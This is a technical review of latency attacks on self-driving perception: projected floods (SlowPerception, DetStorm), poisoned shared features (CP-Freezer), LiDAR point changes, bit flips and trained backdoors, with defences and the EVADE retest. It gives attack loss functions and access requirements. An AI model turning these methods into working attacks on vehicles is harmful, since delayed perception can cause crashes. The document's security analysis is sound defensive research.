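TrackShield does not restore the tracker's accuracy. Under attack, it cut the number of false boxes from 189,508 to 36, but the tracker missed 12,047 of the 12,075 real ones, up from 8,263 without the defence.

This is partly because every new track is young and has too few matches, so TrackShield deletes it while the alarm lasts. Existing tracks gradually stop matching and expire, and within about 130 frames only one or two remain. When the team stopped new tracks from being deleted immediately, the tracker still missed more than 95% of the real objects. The caps may contribute, since they admit the most confident detections first and the attack gives its phantoms high confidence.

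Gu and colleagues argue that a timely but degraded result gives other parts of the vehicle a chance to respond. This depends on those parts receiving a warning, because an almost empty list of objects could otherwise look like an almost empty road. TrackShield could supply one. At least one cap took effect on every attacked frame, compared with 11.2% of clean frames in the accuracy test, so a long unbroken run of capped frames would be suspicious. The team did not connect the defence to a driving system to test such a response.

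On clean video, TrackShield lowered MOTA by 1.06 percentage points and added about 1 millisecond per frame. But a more sensitive alarm setting reduced MOTA to 17.43%, because TrackShield treated nearly every clean frame as an attack. The team also set the caps using clean frames from the test video. Caps calibrated on quiet roads might exclude real pedestrians at a crowded crossing.

TrackShield's caps don't limit computation that happens before the matching step. The team tried a version of BoT-SORT that runs a second neural network on every detected box to compare appearances. The attack raised its tracking time from 108.6 milliseconds to 26.65 seconds per frame, and TrackShield reduced this only to 10.94 seconds. The appearance network took about 10.85 seconds of that because it processed all the boxes before the caps applied. Limiting the boxes before they enter the tracker, as *TrackFlood*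 (2026) proposes for NMS-free detectors, would reduce this time too.

All the attacked images were computed against the undefended pipeline. An attacker who knew about TrackShield could not send more than the permitted number of pairs to the matching step, but might keep the number of phantoms low enough to avoid the alarm, or target computation that TrackShield does not cap, such as the appearance network. Gu and colleagues did not test either approach.

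## SlowPerception and DetStorm: floods projected into the scene

Every flood described so far existed only in stored images or video, except the Daedalus posters, which worked only within two metres of the camera. Two teams have since projected floods onto walls, signs and garage doors, and measured the delay from real camera recordings. *SlowPerception* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) builds on SlowTrack, an earlier attack by several of the same researchers, and overloads the tracker. *Investigating Physical Latency Attacks against Camera-based Perception* (Muller, Song and colleagues, IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2025) presents DetStorm, which targets both NMS and the tracker.

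### Why a digital pattern fails on a road

A digital perturbation can change every pixel, including the sky near the edges of the image, where Phantom Sponges places many of its phantoms. On a real road, an attacker can alter only the surfaces within reach. (Groundswell's designers proposed a lens sticker or a projection but tested neither.)

The number of phantoms falls faster than the share of the image the attacker can use. A pattern creates phantoms only in the area it covers and just around it. Muller and colleagues found that an attacker with 97% of the view available produced 50% of the maximum number of phantoms, and one with 82% available produced only 20%. They suggest that a single pattern on one continuous wall works much better than separate patterns on many small surfaces.

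The pattern also changes on its way to the camera. The surface tints it, other light washes it out, distance and angle alter its size and shape, and the camera adds blur and noise. Muller and colleagues found that a Phantom Sponges pattern computed from dark images affected only dark surfaces, such as roads and shadows.

A projector solves some of these problems because it can cover a much larger area than a poster and switch patterns from moment to moment.

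### SlowPerception: new box shapes for new tracks

SlowTrack moves its phantoms between regions of the image so that they do not match existing tracks. This wastes space when the attacker has only one wall. If the wall has room for 200 phantom boxes and is divided into five regions, SlowTrack can show 40 phantoms at a time and build up 5 × 40 = 200 tracks.

SlowPerception uses the whole wall for every pattern and varies the shape of the boxes instead. One pattern produces wide, flat boxes, another produces tall, narrow ones, and others fall in between. A wide box overlaps poorly with a tall one in the same place, so the tracker usually starts a new track. With five patterns, the wall could produce 200 phantoms at a time and up to 5 × 200 = 1,000 tracks. Ma and colleagues model tracking time as proportional to

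detections × tracks².

In this example, that gives 40 × 200² = 1.6 million for SlowTrack and 200 × 1,000² = 200 million for SlowPerception, 125 times as much.

To produce the different shapes, the loss adds a third term to the familiar ones for confidence scores and box area:

L_ratio = average of (width / height − target ratio)².

Each pattern has its own target ratio. The projector plays the patterns as a video and repeats each one before the tracker deletes that pattern's tracks. The timing did not need to be exact, and a simple loop worked in the physical trials.

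To prepare the patterns for real surfaces, the team trained a small neural network to predict how a projected colour will look to a camera. They then optimised the patterns under random changes in colour, position, perspective, blur and noise, much as the Daedalus team did for their posters.

Most phantoms never appear in the tracker's output because they do not pass its probation period. In a test on stored driving video, an average of 3.9 tracks reached the output, although the tracker held about 2,400 in memory. Ma and colleagues point out that this makes a car less likely to brake for phantoms before the delay causes a crash. The same test casts doubt on the theoretical advantage over SlowTrack. Switching to SlowTrack's strategy raised the number of tracks in the output to 13.2 but lowered the delay only from 3.2 to 3.1 seconds.

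### What the parking-lot trials measured

The physical trials took place in two campus parking lots, one with a U-turn and one with a left turn. The team projected the patterns and filmed the scene from the viewpoint of a passing car. They then ran the videos through YOLOv5 and three trackers on desktop and server computers, not on a self-driving car in motion.

For comparison, Phantom Sponges and SlowTrack were adapted for projection. The table shows each tracker's processing time per frame, averaged over both scenes and three computers. The clean figures come from public driving videos, not from the parking lots.

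| Tracker | Clean video | Phantom Sponges | SlowTrack | SlowPerception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORT | 0.01 s | 0.08 s | 0.10 s | 1.48 s |
| OC-SORT | 0.01 s | 0.10 s | 0.19 s | 0.94 s |
| BoostTrack+ | 0.08 s | 0.58 s | 0.55 s | 4.69 s |

The paper reports an average of 2.5 seconds, although its 18 individual results average 2.4. They range from 0.8 to 5.7 seconds, so even the shortest is far beyond a 33-millisecond deadline. The slowest tracker, BoostTrack+, accounts for about two thirds of the total. It also compares the appearance of objects, which requires extra computation for every box. Without BoostTrack+, the average is 1.2 seconds.

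Almost none of this delay comes from NMS, which took about 2 milliseconds both under attack and on clean driving video. The tracker accounts for 99% of the time, with an average of 1,918 tracks in memory. SlowPerception is therefore evidence that a projected flood can overload a tracker, but not that it can overload NMS.

### DetStorm: a pattern for each kind of surface

DetStorm first finds surfaces to project onto. The attacker points a camera at the scene, and a neural network divides the view into zones such as road, car, building and sign, ignoring the sky and windows. DetStorm stores a universal pattern for each of 119 kinds of surface. It cuts each pattern to the shape of its zone and joins the pieces into one image for the projector. A laptop repeated these steps about 28 times a second, so the projection could follow changes in the scene.

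The phantoms also have to survive different versions of NMS. Besides the standard version, Muller and colleagues describe two alternatives that rely on distance instead of IoU: DIoU uses the straight-line distance between the centres of boxes, and Confluence adds the horizontal and vertical distances and weights the result by confidence. DetStorm minimises

λ₁ × L_count + λ₂ × (L_straight + L_grid + L_overlap) / 3.

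The first term rewards candidates that reach the confidence threshold. L_straight and L_grid measure the two kinds of distance between boxes, and L_overlap is the largest area that any two boxes share.

All of DetStorm's phantoms survived all three versions of NMS. For Phantom Sponges, 79% survived DIoU and 68% survived Confluence. The paper's explanation for the difference is doubtful. According to the paper, both alternatives delete boxes that are close together, yet minimising the distance terms pushes boxes closer together. Either the overlap term is responsible for DetStorm's success or the printed formulas have the wrong sign. Survival adds little to NMS time and mainly affects the tracker.

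### The sixfold increase and the 8.1 seconds

DetStorm's two headline figures come from different experiments. The 506% average increase in objects comes from a simulation in which the team overlaid patterns on 1,000 driving images, limited to surfaces that a projector could reach. Phantom Sponges, restricted to the same surfaces, achieved an increase of 487%. DetStorm therefore produced only slightly more objects than the older attack, although its longest delays were 1.4 to 4 times as long, depending on the device. (By the paper's formula, an increase of 506% means about six times as many objects. Elsewhere the paper treats a value of 1 as no change, which would make it five times.)

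The 8.1-second figure comes from the physical trials. The team made 34 attacks on a research vehicle in residential and commercial areas, 15 of them in daylight, with a human driver in control. They recorded the camera's view and later replayed it on five devices while the vehicle was stationary.

| Device | Clean images | Simulation, longest | Physical trials, average | Physical trials, longest |
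|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Nano | 0.13 s | 4.38 s | 7.17 s | 8.1 s |
| Jetson TX2 | 0.11 s | 3.8 s | 3.2 s | 6.05 s |
| RTX 2080 Ti (in the vehicle) | 0.06 s | 1.52 s | 1.79 s | 3.0 s |
| RTX 3070 | 0.03 s | 0.5 s | 0.18 s | 0.6 s |
| RTX 3080 | 0.01 s | 0.4 s | 0.17 s | 0.56 s |

The longest delay occurred on the Jetson Nano, a small embedded computer, not on the test vehicle's hardware. The average delay on the RTX 3080 was about a fortieth of the Nano's. Purdue University's *Purdue researchers uncover vulnerability in autonomous vehicle vision systems* (2025) gives the 8.1 seconds as a delay in decision-making without naming the device. A reviewer of the conference paper questioned whether such low-power devices were relevant to high-end systems. Muller and colleagues replied that low-cost autonomous vehicles use them widely, and that specialised automotive computers were outside their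 study's scope.

A sixfold increase in objects could raise processing time from hundredths of a second to seconds partly because tracking time grows faster than the number of objects. If detections and tracks both rise sixfold, the formula used for SlowPerception gives 6 × 6² = 216 times as much work. The sixfold increase also counts only the boxes that survive NMS, and many more may enter it. Muller and colleagues do not give the number of candidates, but they found that capping candidates reduced the delay sharply only when the cap was about 3,000 or lower. This suggests that several thousand usually entered NMS.

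The reported time for NMS is still hard to explain. Across the experiments, tracking took 42% of the total time on average, NMS 41% and the detector 17%. If those shares held for the RTX 2080 Ti, NMS would have taken about 0.7 seconds per frame. In SlowPerception's tests on the same GPU model, NMS took at most 2 milliseconds in the physical trials and 19 milliseconds on stored driving video. When Overload sent up to 24,000 candidates to NMS, an older GTX 1080 Ti still finished the whole detection pipeline in 62 milliseconds.

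Other timings are also puzzling. The detector slowed down as the number of objects grew, even though a YOLO network does the same amount of work for every image. In the simulation, applying the RTX 2080 Ti's average slowdown to the clean speed in the table gives about 3.4 seconds per frame, but the longest measured time was 1.52 seconds. Differences in software, image size or the way the team timed each stage could explain some of this. The total delays are better evidence than the breakdown by stage, and the results for NMS need an independent check.

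As with SlowPerception, trackers that examine appearance were especially slow. StrongSORT++ increased DetStorm's relative slowdown to about nine times its value with SORT.

### Crashes in simulation

SlowPerception's 97% is the average rate of two kinds of failure, collisions and running a stop sign, though it is often read as a collision rate, and Gu and colleagues describe it that way in their survey. In one scenario, another vehicle moved into the simulated car's lane, and the car crashed in 80% of runs at 25 miles an hour and in every run at 30 and 35. In the other, the car drove through a stop sign in every run at all three speeds. With ten runs per speed, the collision rate alone was 28 out of 30, or 93%.

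Ma and colleagues injected a delay of about 0.9 seconds, the average in the physical results for OC-SORT, the least affected tracker. These failures therefore occurred with a delay much shorter than 2.5 seconds. As in the SlowTrack simulations, the car received late results but did not process the attacked images. The delay was measured in parking-lot scenes, while the simulated car drove at 25 to 35 miles an hour. The team did not show that a projector could cause the same delay at those speeds.

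Muller and colleagues simulated a car approaching a stalled vehicle at a junction, with the pattern projected onto that vehicle. The car ran Autoware, an open-source driving system that uses a camera and LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light. Whenever the added delay reached 0.27 seconds, the camera system failed to respond to the stalled vehicle. In clear weather, LiDAR detected the vehicle at the last moment and the car braked at nearly twice the rate considered safe. In simulated rain, LiDAR missed it and the car crashed every time.

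The 0.27-second threshold applies only to this scenario. The average delays on the RTX 3070 and 3080 were below it, but the longest were above it. On the test vehicle's own graphics card, the average delay was more than six times the threshold.

### Light, surfaces and access

A projected pattern has to be visible against other light. DetStorm's brightest pattern areas were on average 81% brighter than their surroundings, and about 69% brighter in the night-time trials. Brighter patterns require a more powerful projector and are easier for people to notice. SlowPerception still worked in the brighter of two parking lots, which had about twice as much light as the other, but Ma and colleagues list brightness as a limitation. They did not try to disguise their patterns.

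Suitable surfaces are also scarce. Muller and colleagues estimate that the attack needs at least half of the camera's view to cause a significant delay, compared with about 30% for an earlier projector attack that misdirects a tracker. Their method works best in built-up areas and poorly in open country. In a test with a fixed projector, the effect also depended on the camera's distance from the wall. At one metre, a camera facing the wall recorded no increase in objects, partly because it could not see the whole pattern. The effect was strongest at three metres, the greatest distance tested.

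The road trials used distances of up to eight metres. A car travelling at 30 miles an hour covers that in about 0.6 seconds, so these results are more relevant to parking and slow turns than to ordinary driving. To prolong the attack, an attacker would have to follow the victim with a projector on another vehicle, or possibly a drone. Gu and colleagues stress that both attacks need active equipment at the scene, unlike a printed patch, which the attacker can leave behind.

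Both attacks require detailed knowledge of the detector, but not of the tracker. DetStorm patterns made for one size of YOLOv5 caused no delay on the other sizes, or on YOLOv3 and YOLOv4. In 63% of these transfers, the pattern suppressed detections of real objects instead. An attacker who designed a pattern for the wrong model might therefore fail to delay the car's perception but still make it miss real objects.

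SlowPerception showed the same dependence. On stored driving video, a pattern made for YOLOv5 caused a delay of 4.1 seconds on that model but only 0.02 to 0.03 seconds of total processing time on YOLOv3 and YOLOv4. Training on all three models produced delays of at least 3 seconds on each. Ma and colleagues call this black-box transfer, but every model that slowed down had been part of the training. A pattern trained on YOLOv5 and YOLOv4 had almost no effect on YOLOv3. (The EVADE retest did not include DetStorm, and its claim that DetStorm inherits the weaknesses of Phantom Sponges is an inference.)

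### Defences, including against an attacker who expects them

Both teams tested image filters against an attacker who knows about them, which the Underload and TrackShield studies did not do. In SlowPerception's tests on stored driving video, blurring and a noise-removing network initially cut the number of tracks to about 500, but optimising the patterns with the filter in place restored most of the flood. Stronger filtering could stop even the adapted attack, but it greatly reduced ordinary accuracy. In DetStorm's tests, three filters removed at least half of the phantoms while keeping at least 70% of the real detections, but the adapted patterns evaded all three.

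Speeding up the detector did not help either. Muller and colleagues converted YOLOv5 to lower-precision arithmetic and ran it with NVIDIA's acceleration software. The pipeline became 7.6% faster on clean images but 8.1% slower under attack, because most of the delay arose outside the network.

They also tried PercepGuard, a defence that checks whether an object's movement fits its class. It identified the phantoms, but only after the delayed detection results had arrived, too late to prevent the simulated collision. Muller said in Purdue University's announcement that an attacker who can delay perception can also delay defences.

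Limiting the work before it begins avoids this problem. Ma and colleagues suggest capping the number of tracks but do not test this. Muller and colleagues varied the cap on candidates entering NMS, and the delay fell quickly on all five devices once the cap dropped to about 3,000. They reject this defence because phantoms with very high scores could crowd out real objects. That is a serious objection to a small cap, but they did not measure how many real objects a cap of 3,000 would lose. An ordinary driving image produces only about 80 candidates, so a cap of 3,000 would rarely affect normal driving. An attacker would need about 3,000 phantoms that outscore the real objects to crowd them out.

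## CP-Freezer and other floods that do not come through the camera

To flood a detector by projection, an attacker needs a large surface, dim light and a projector close to the victim. Attackers can avoid these limits by sending false data over the radio, altering LiDAR readings, flipping bits in the detector's memory or tampering with its training. All four methods exploit the quadratic running time of NMS.

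### Perception shared between vehicles

In cooperative perception, vehicles exchange sensor data by radio so that each can detect objects hidden from its own sensors. Sharing raw LiDAR data would take about 4 megabytes per frame, too much for the available radio bandwidth. Sharing only finished boxes takes little bandwidth but gives less accurate results. Most recent systems therefore share features, the intermediate values that a neural network computes from the sensor data:

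1. Each vehicle turns its LiDAR points into a feature map, a grid of numbers describing the scene from above.
2. It sends the map to nearby vehicles.
3. The receiving vehicle aligns the maps with its own position and fuses them.
4. A detection network proposes three-dimensional candidate boxes from the fused map.
5. NMS removes the duplicates.

*CP-FREEZER* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) targets NMS as the step that a single malicious vehicle could slow down most. Jamming the radio would only make the victim fall back on its own sensors. Fusion takes longer as the number of vehicles grows, so slowing it would require many malicious ones. The neural networks do a fixed amount of work, which leaves an attacker no way to add to their running time.

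The attacker controls one participating vehicle and has white-box access to the victim's model. Before sending its feature map, the vehicle adds a perturbation that minimises

0.1 × L_conf + L_shape + L_vertical.

L_conf is the average of max(0, T − score) over every possible box, where T is the confidence threshold. As in Phantom Sponges, boxes above the threshold add nothing to the loss. Because the possible boxes cover the whole map, raising their scores everywhere also spreads the phantoms out.

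L_shape is the share of candidates that exceed a maximum length or width, such as 5 metres. It reduces overlap, like the area term in Phantom Sponges. L_vertical is the share of candidates outside a plausible height range, such as 1 to 3 metres. Both terms also help the phantoms pass the checks that some systems use to discard impossible boxes.

As printed, these last two terms count unsuitable boxes. A tiny change to the feature map usually leaves the count unchanged, so the gradient is zero and cannot guide the optimisation. The team's code may use a smoother version, but the paper does not test the terms separately, so L_conf may produce most of the attack's effect.

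The attacker must also cope with radio delay, because it has only the victim's previous feature map when the attack begins. CP-Freezer shifts and rotates the old maps to allow for both vehicles' movement. For one fusion method, Where2comm, this correction raised the increase in candidates from 3.5 to 37.8 times the clean number.

### Seconds of delay from one sender

The team tested four fusion methods on OPV2V, a simulated driving dataset with two to five connected vehicles per scene. These are the averages on an RTX 2080 Super, the graphics card in their test vehicle, as given in the version that the CP-Freezer team presented at the AI conference AAAI in 2026:

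| Fusion method | Candidates, clean → attacked | Time per frame, clean → attacked | Attacked frames over 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttFusion | 44 → 1,236 | 0.039 → 2.981 s | 99.6% |
| CoAlign | 47 → 1,603 | 0.050 → 4.078 s | 100% |
| V2VAM | 21 → 340 | 0.042 → 1.011 s | 15.3% |
| Where2comm | 19 → 506 | 0.051 → 2.251 s | 96.9% |

CP-Freezer's headline result, a slowdown of over 90 times to more than 3 seconds a frame with 100% success, applies only to CoAlign. An attack counted as successful if a frame took more than 1.5 seconds, a limit taken from research on collision warnings. On a faster RTX 4090, average times ranged from 0.48 to 1.73 seconds, and only CoAlign regularly exceeded the limit. Even the shortest of these averages is more than 14 times a 33-millisecond deadline.

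The "real-world vehicle testbed" was a real car's computer processing the simulated dataset. The team loaded the data directly instead of sending it by radio, and the car did not drive. The test measured processing time on realistic hardware, but not whether the attack would work between moving vehicles. Computing the perturbation took 50 milliseconds per iteration, and the experiments used ten steps. If each step is one iteration, the attacker needs half a second per frame, and the victim may be several frames ahead by then.

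An attacker who can alter shared features has much more freedom than one limited to pixels. CP-Freezer directly changes the feature values used for fusion, so distance and lighting do not matter. It can change the whole shared feature map and update it for each frame, and no driver would see the change. The published objective sets no limit on the perturbation's size. One malicious vehicle could also affect several others.

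The attacker must still be an accepted participant and know the victim's model. The victim also fuses its own features and those of honest vehicles, which limits the attacker's influence.

### An accuracy defence that adds delay

ROBOSAC is a defence against vehicles that send false data to make others miss objects or see phantoms. It tries different groups of senders until it finds one that appears trustworthy. Against CP-Freezer it raised mean average precision from zero to between 0.71 and 0.77, but each attempt reran the slowed pipeline. For AttFusion on the RTX 4090, this raised the added processing time from 81 to 778 times the clean time, or roughly 14 seconds per frame.

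Training the models on attacked data did not help either. Three of the four lost all their accuracy. V2VAM remained accurate, but the attack still increased its processing time by 18.7 times the clean value.

The team's reasoning about jamming suggests another defence, which they did not test. If a vehicle can fall back on its own sensors when the radio fails, it could do the same when fusion runs late, provided its own detector runs separately from fusion.

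### SlowLiDAR: moving or adding points

Single-vehicle LiDAR detectors also use NMS. In *SlowLiDAR* (2023), Liu, Wu and colleagues attacked six of them by moving existing points or adding up to 3% more.

The attack's objective has one term that raises confidence scores to the threshold, another that penalises large boxes that are close together, and a third that keeps the altered points near the original ones. Many LiDAR detectors first divide space into cells and record only whether each cell contains a point. This step has no useful gradient, so the team replaced it with a smooth approximation while computing the attack.

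Moving the points increased the number of candidates by 35 to 539 times the clean number, but the delay depended heavily on the software. On an RTX 3090 Ti, total processing time rose by 85 times the clean value for the detector PIXOR but by only 3.1 times for PointPillars, even though PointPillars had a far larger increase in candidates. Detectors with NMS written in Python were generally more vulnerable than those with NMS in C++, a faster language.

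The attack transferred poorly to other detectors. Points optimised for PIXOR increased its number of candidates by 35 times the clean number, but increased the numbers for two other detectors by less than twice their clean numbers. Liu and colleagues also tested the attack only digitally, and did not try to produce the points by interfering with a real sensor. When they restricted the changes to directions in which a LiDAR sensor fires its lasers, the increase for PIXOR fell from 35 to 13 times the clean number.

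### Flipping bits in the model

An attacker can also alter the detector instead of the sensor data. The Rowhammer technique reads one row of a memory chip so rapidly that electrical interference flips bits in neighbouring rows. In *Bit-Flip Induced Latency Attacks in Object Detection* (2025), Sistla, Wen and colleagues worked out which bits of a YOLO model would cause the largest flood if flipped.

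Their method computes how each of the model's parameters affects a loss that raises background objectness and shrinks boxes. It then changes a few influential parameters, mainly in their most significant bits. The detector applies the same parameters across the whole image, so one change can create phantoms everywhere. These are the results on COCO:

| Model | Bits flipped | Candidates, clean → attacked | Average time, clean → attacked |
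|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 31 | 125 → 38,457 | 3.5 → 71.6 ms |
| YOLOv4 | 26 | 81 → 39,881 | 1.6 → 6.4 ms |
| YOLOv5 | 31 | 551 → 29,865 | 1.5 → 20.4 ms |
| YOLOv7 | 27 | 131 → 10,728 | 2.1 → 69.0 ms |

The headline figure of 71.6 milliseconds, 20.4 times the clean time, is the total time under attack, not the added delay. YOLOv7 slowed by a larger factor, 32.8. The clean times are so short that they probably cover only NMS. The number of candidates does not explain the differences between models, since YOLOv4 had the most candidates but the shortest time under attack. Some counts exceed the 25,200 candidates that YOLOv5 produces for a 640 by 640 image, so the team may have used larger images or counted a candidate once for each class.

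The attacker needs the model's parameters, some test images and a malicious program running on the victim's computer. Sistla and colleagues left the practical implementation to future work, so their results show what the bit flips would do but not how reliably an attacker could cause them.

### Floods that wait for a trigger

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and later activates with a trigger. In *Detector Collapse* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), the attacker controls training and teaches the detector to produce a flood of phantom detections when the trigger appears anywhere in the image. A customer might get such a model from an outside training service or an untrusted download.

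On an RTX 3090, the trigger slowed YOLOv5 from 6.3 to 137.5 milliseconds per image. On clean COCO images, the model's mean average precision was 34.5%, compared with 35.3% for an ordinary model, so a routine accuracy test would reveal little. With the trigger present, mean average precision fell to 2.1%.

The trigger can be a real object. The team trained the detector on varied, computer-edited pictures of a basketball, then filmed a real one. The backdoor activated in about 75% of frames on average across distances of 1 to 5 metres, but in only 40.5% at the farthest position. Neither retraining on clean images nor removing little-used neurons restored accuracy when the trigger was present. The team did not report whether either measure reduced the delay.

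The attack in *Event Burst Trigger* (Baek, Lee and Lee, 2026) required only the ability to alter some of the training data. It targeted SpikeYOLO, a detector for event cameras, whose pixels register only changes in brightness. SpikeYOLO is a spiking neural network, whose artificial neurons add up incoming signals over time and fire when the total passes a threshold.

The team added sparse noise to some training frames and labelled them with many tiny fake objects, so the detector learned to produce a flood of false detections when it saw similar noise. Fake boxes of a size that one of the detector's grids handles raised NMS time to between 2.6 and 2.8 milliseconds, while boxes too small or too large for any grid raised it to only about 0.5 milliseconds.

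The strongest version raised NMS time from 0.165 to 6.66 milliseconds, which the paper describes as a 38-fold increase. But the whole process slowed by only 16%, from 42.6 to 49.5 milliseconds, so a system with a 50-millisecond deadline would still have met it on average. This version also lowered mean average precision from 66.6% to 56.7%, a loss that a buyer comparing models might notice.

### Access, persistence and detection

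These routes need different kinds of access and leave evidence in different places. The last column lists possible places to look, inferred from how each attack works. The papers did not test these checks.

| Route | Access needed | How long the effect lasts | Where a defender could look |
|---|---|---|---|
| CP-Freezer | A participating vehicle and the victim's model | While malicious messages arrive | Unusual values in shared features |
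| SlowLiDAR | The victim's LiDAR data and model | Only on altered frames | Misplaced or extra points |
| Bit flips | A program on the victim's computer and the model's parameters | Every frame until the software reloads the model | Parameters in memory that differ from the stored copy |
| *Detector Collapse* | Control of training | Stays in the model, but acts only with the trigger | Slow responses to particular objects |
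| *Event Burst Trigger* | Part of the training data | Stays in the model, but acts only with the trigger | Training frames with many fake boxes |

A backdoor is hard to find if the defender does not know the trigger. Baek and colleagues tried STRIP, a detection method that blends an input with others and checks how stable the model's answer is, but it did little better than chance. They recommend monitoring the number of candidates and the time NMS takes, which could reveal a flood from any of these routes, though only once it has begun.

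Gu and colleagues make a similar point about prevention. An attack's route determines which defences can detect it, but a limit on how many candidates enter NMS applies whatever the route. *SlowLiDAR* offers some support for such a limit, because it found little room to slow one family of LiDAR detectors, which always generate thousands of candidates and then apply a fairly low cap.

The cap has to be low enough for the software to process the candidates quickly, however. The programs that CP-Freezer attacked admitted at most 1,000 candidates to NMS by default, fewer than the average attacked frame produced for AttFusion or CoAlign. A thousand candidates make only 499,500 pairs, yet processing took seconds. Lower caps, down to 400, still allowed increases of up to 20 times the clean time. Clean frames averaged fewer than 50 candidates, so a cap of 100 might be practical. That would allow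 4,950 pairs, about a hundredth as many as a cap of 1,000, but could exclude real vehicles in dense traffic.

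## EVADE: the published attacks retested under deployment settings

The teams that designed the attacks reported most of the delays described so far, and each chose its own model, hardware and software settings. *Latency NMS Attacks* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, used a test framework called EVADE to retest four of the attacks under conditions closer to those of a finished product. It concluded that NMS latency attacks, in their current form, are "just fantasy". In their September 2026 survey, Gu and colleagues accept that the attacks transfer poorly, but argue that EVADE's main measure does not show how much work NMS does.

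### What carried over and what did not

EVADE covers the four NMS attacks with public code: Daedalus, Phantom Sponges, Overload, and the variant of Phantom Sponges by Schoof and colleagues. The study generated 114 sets of attacked images and spans 15 YOLO models, three datasets, three defences and seven hardware platforms. It also includes three export formats, which are file formats for running a trained model efficiently on a particular device, and INT8 quantisation, which stores the model's numbers as 8-bit integers to save memory and time.

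The attacks worked only on the exact model they were made for, and failed if the YOLO version or even just the model size changed. The universal patterns also failed on images from another dataset, even when both datasets showed driving scenes. But all four attacks still worked after the model was converted to other export formats, and Overload also worked on INT8 models.

An attacker therefore needs to know which model a product contains, but not how the developer packaged it. If a company converts the public YOLOv5s file for its own device, an attacker can prepare the images using that file. A company that trains the model further on its own data may be safer, although further training changes the model less than switching to another version does.

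The original papers had already found little transfer between models. The failure on other datasets is more damaging, because a universal pattern is supposed to work on frames the attacker has never seen. This failure also conflicts with the video test in *Phantom Sponges*, so success may depend on how similar the two datasets are.

### A time budget and a maximum number of boxes

Monteuuis and colleagues assessed the hardware by running NMS on artificial lists of boxes and measuring how its running time grew with the length of the list, rather than by timing every attack on every platform. They then calculated how many candidates would use up an application's time budget, which they set at 100 to 500 milliseconds, and compared that number with the maximum the model can produce.

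When NMS ran on a graphics processor (GPU), no model could produce enough candidates to exceed the budget. On an ordinary processor (CPU), YOLOv5 could reach a threshold of 2 seconds, while YOLOv8 stayed below 500 milliseconds. The CPU results fit the quadratic growth of NMS, since YOLOv8 has a third as many candidates as YOLOv5 and so about a ninth as many pairs, which would take about 0.22 seconds.

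Unlike timing the attacks one by one, this method also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, because a better objective or a larger perturbation cannot push a model past its maximum output. Its weakness, as Gu and colleagues point out, is that the conclusion about hardware comes from synthetic counts and not from measurements of each attack. Synthetic lists may also miss delays that arise when other programs use the same processor.

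The conclusion also depends heavily on the budget. For example, Overload's times on larger GPUs fall within EVADE's budget but are too long for a camera that delivers 30 frames a second.

### Why Overload still took 230 milliseconds on a Jetson

Overload exceeded the lower end of EVADE's range on one GPU device, the Jetson NX. Chen and colleagues measured an average of 230 milliseconds per attacked image, compared with 23 per clean image. They used YOLOv5s at 640 by 640 pixels, converted it to NVIDIA's TensorRT format and processed one image at a time.

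The choice of model explains much of the difference. Their results for the smaller YOLOv5n show how sharply the delay rises on this device. The added time below is relative to the median time for clean images, 11.5 milliseconds.

| Candidates entering NMS | Added time |
|---|---|
| 5,893 | 3.2 ms |
| 11,925 | 11.1 ms |
| 16,405 | 28.3 ms |
| 20,923 | 196.8 ms |
| 22,363 | 117.4 ms |
| 23,396 | 247.2 ms |

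YOLOv8 produces at most 8,400 candidates, so the erratic times above 20,000 don't apply to it. Its maximum falls between the first two rows, which suggests an added delay of roughly 3 to 11 milliseconds on the same computer. Testing 15 YOLO models, many of them recent, will therefore make the attacks look weaker than testing YOLOv5 alone.

The hardware matters too. Wang and colleagues obtained an even longer time, 418.5 milliseconds, with YOLOv5s on a Jetson Xavier NX. Both results fall between 100 and 500 milliseconds, so EVADE's conclusion about GPUs cannot hold for every small device and every budget in its range, though it may well hold for faster GPUs or for the 500-millisecond budget.

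A third possible reason is the NMS software. The version Wang and colleagues examined splits the work between GPU and CPU, so "NMS on a GPU" can include a copying delay and some work on a slower processor. A version that keeps everything on the GPU would avoid the copying, but it would still have more work to do when there are more boxes. The same team found that TensorRT's own NMS component also slows down as the number of candidates grows. Across models converted to TensorRT and ONNX, another common format, they measured slowdowns of 1.1 to 13.5 times under Overload.

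Gu and colleagues complain that the original evaluations did not state the settings that matter most: image resolution, confidence threshold, the limit on candidates before NMS, and the NMS software. The complaint is slightly overstated, since *Overload* gives the resolution and *Phantom Sponges* gives the confidence threshold. But without all four settings, readers cannot tell whether two slowdown figures come from the same workload.

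### Six limits, in the order the code applies them

Much of the dispute depends on the order of operations in Ultralytics' software, which many YOLO users run unchanged. The table follows the order Gu and colleagues describe.

| Step | Usual value | Effect on a flood |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The network outputs its candidates | 25,200 for YOLOv5, 8,400 for YOLOv8 | Sets the largest possible flood |
| 2. The confidence filter discards low scores | Often 0.25 | Removes weak candidates but sets no maximum |
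| 3. *max_nms* keeps the highest-scoring candidates | 30,000 | Limits how many enter NMS |
| 4. NMS removes duplicates | Depends on the IoU threshold | Does the work that the attack is meant to increase |
| 5. *max_det* shortens the list of results | 300 | Limits how many boxes reach the next program |
| 6. A time limit stops work on the batch | Depends on the software | Skips images that are still waiting |

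(The table puts the time limit last because, in the mechanism that Chen and colleagues describe, it takes effect only after an image is finished.)

The setting *max_nms* is an admission cap, like those in TrackShield. It could stop a flood, but its default of 30,000 candidates is too high. Neither YOLOv5 nor YOLOv8 can produce that many from an image of 640 by 640 pixels. At 1,280 by 1,280 pixels, they can produce 100,800 and 33,600 respectively, so the cap would take effect. It would still allow about 450 million pairs, more than YOLOv5 can produce at the smaller size.

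A much lower cap might work without affecting ordinary images. In the main Jetson test, the attacked YOLOv5s image with the shortest running time had 4,098 candidates and took 18.7 milliseconds, about 2 more than a typical clean image. No clean image listed in that test's table had more than 234 candidates. A cap of 4,000 would therefore leave a wide margin for normal scenes and should remove nearly all of the delay on that device. This is an inference from the timings, since Chen and colleagues did not run the attack with such a cap.

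The *max_det* setting limits how many boxes the detector outputs, like the 500-box limit in the SlowTrack tests. This reduces the load on the tracker or planner that receives the boxes, but not on NMS, which has already run.

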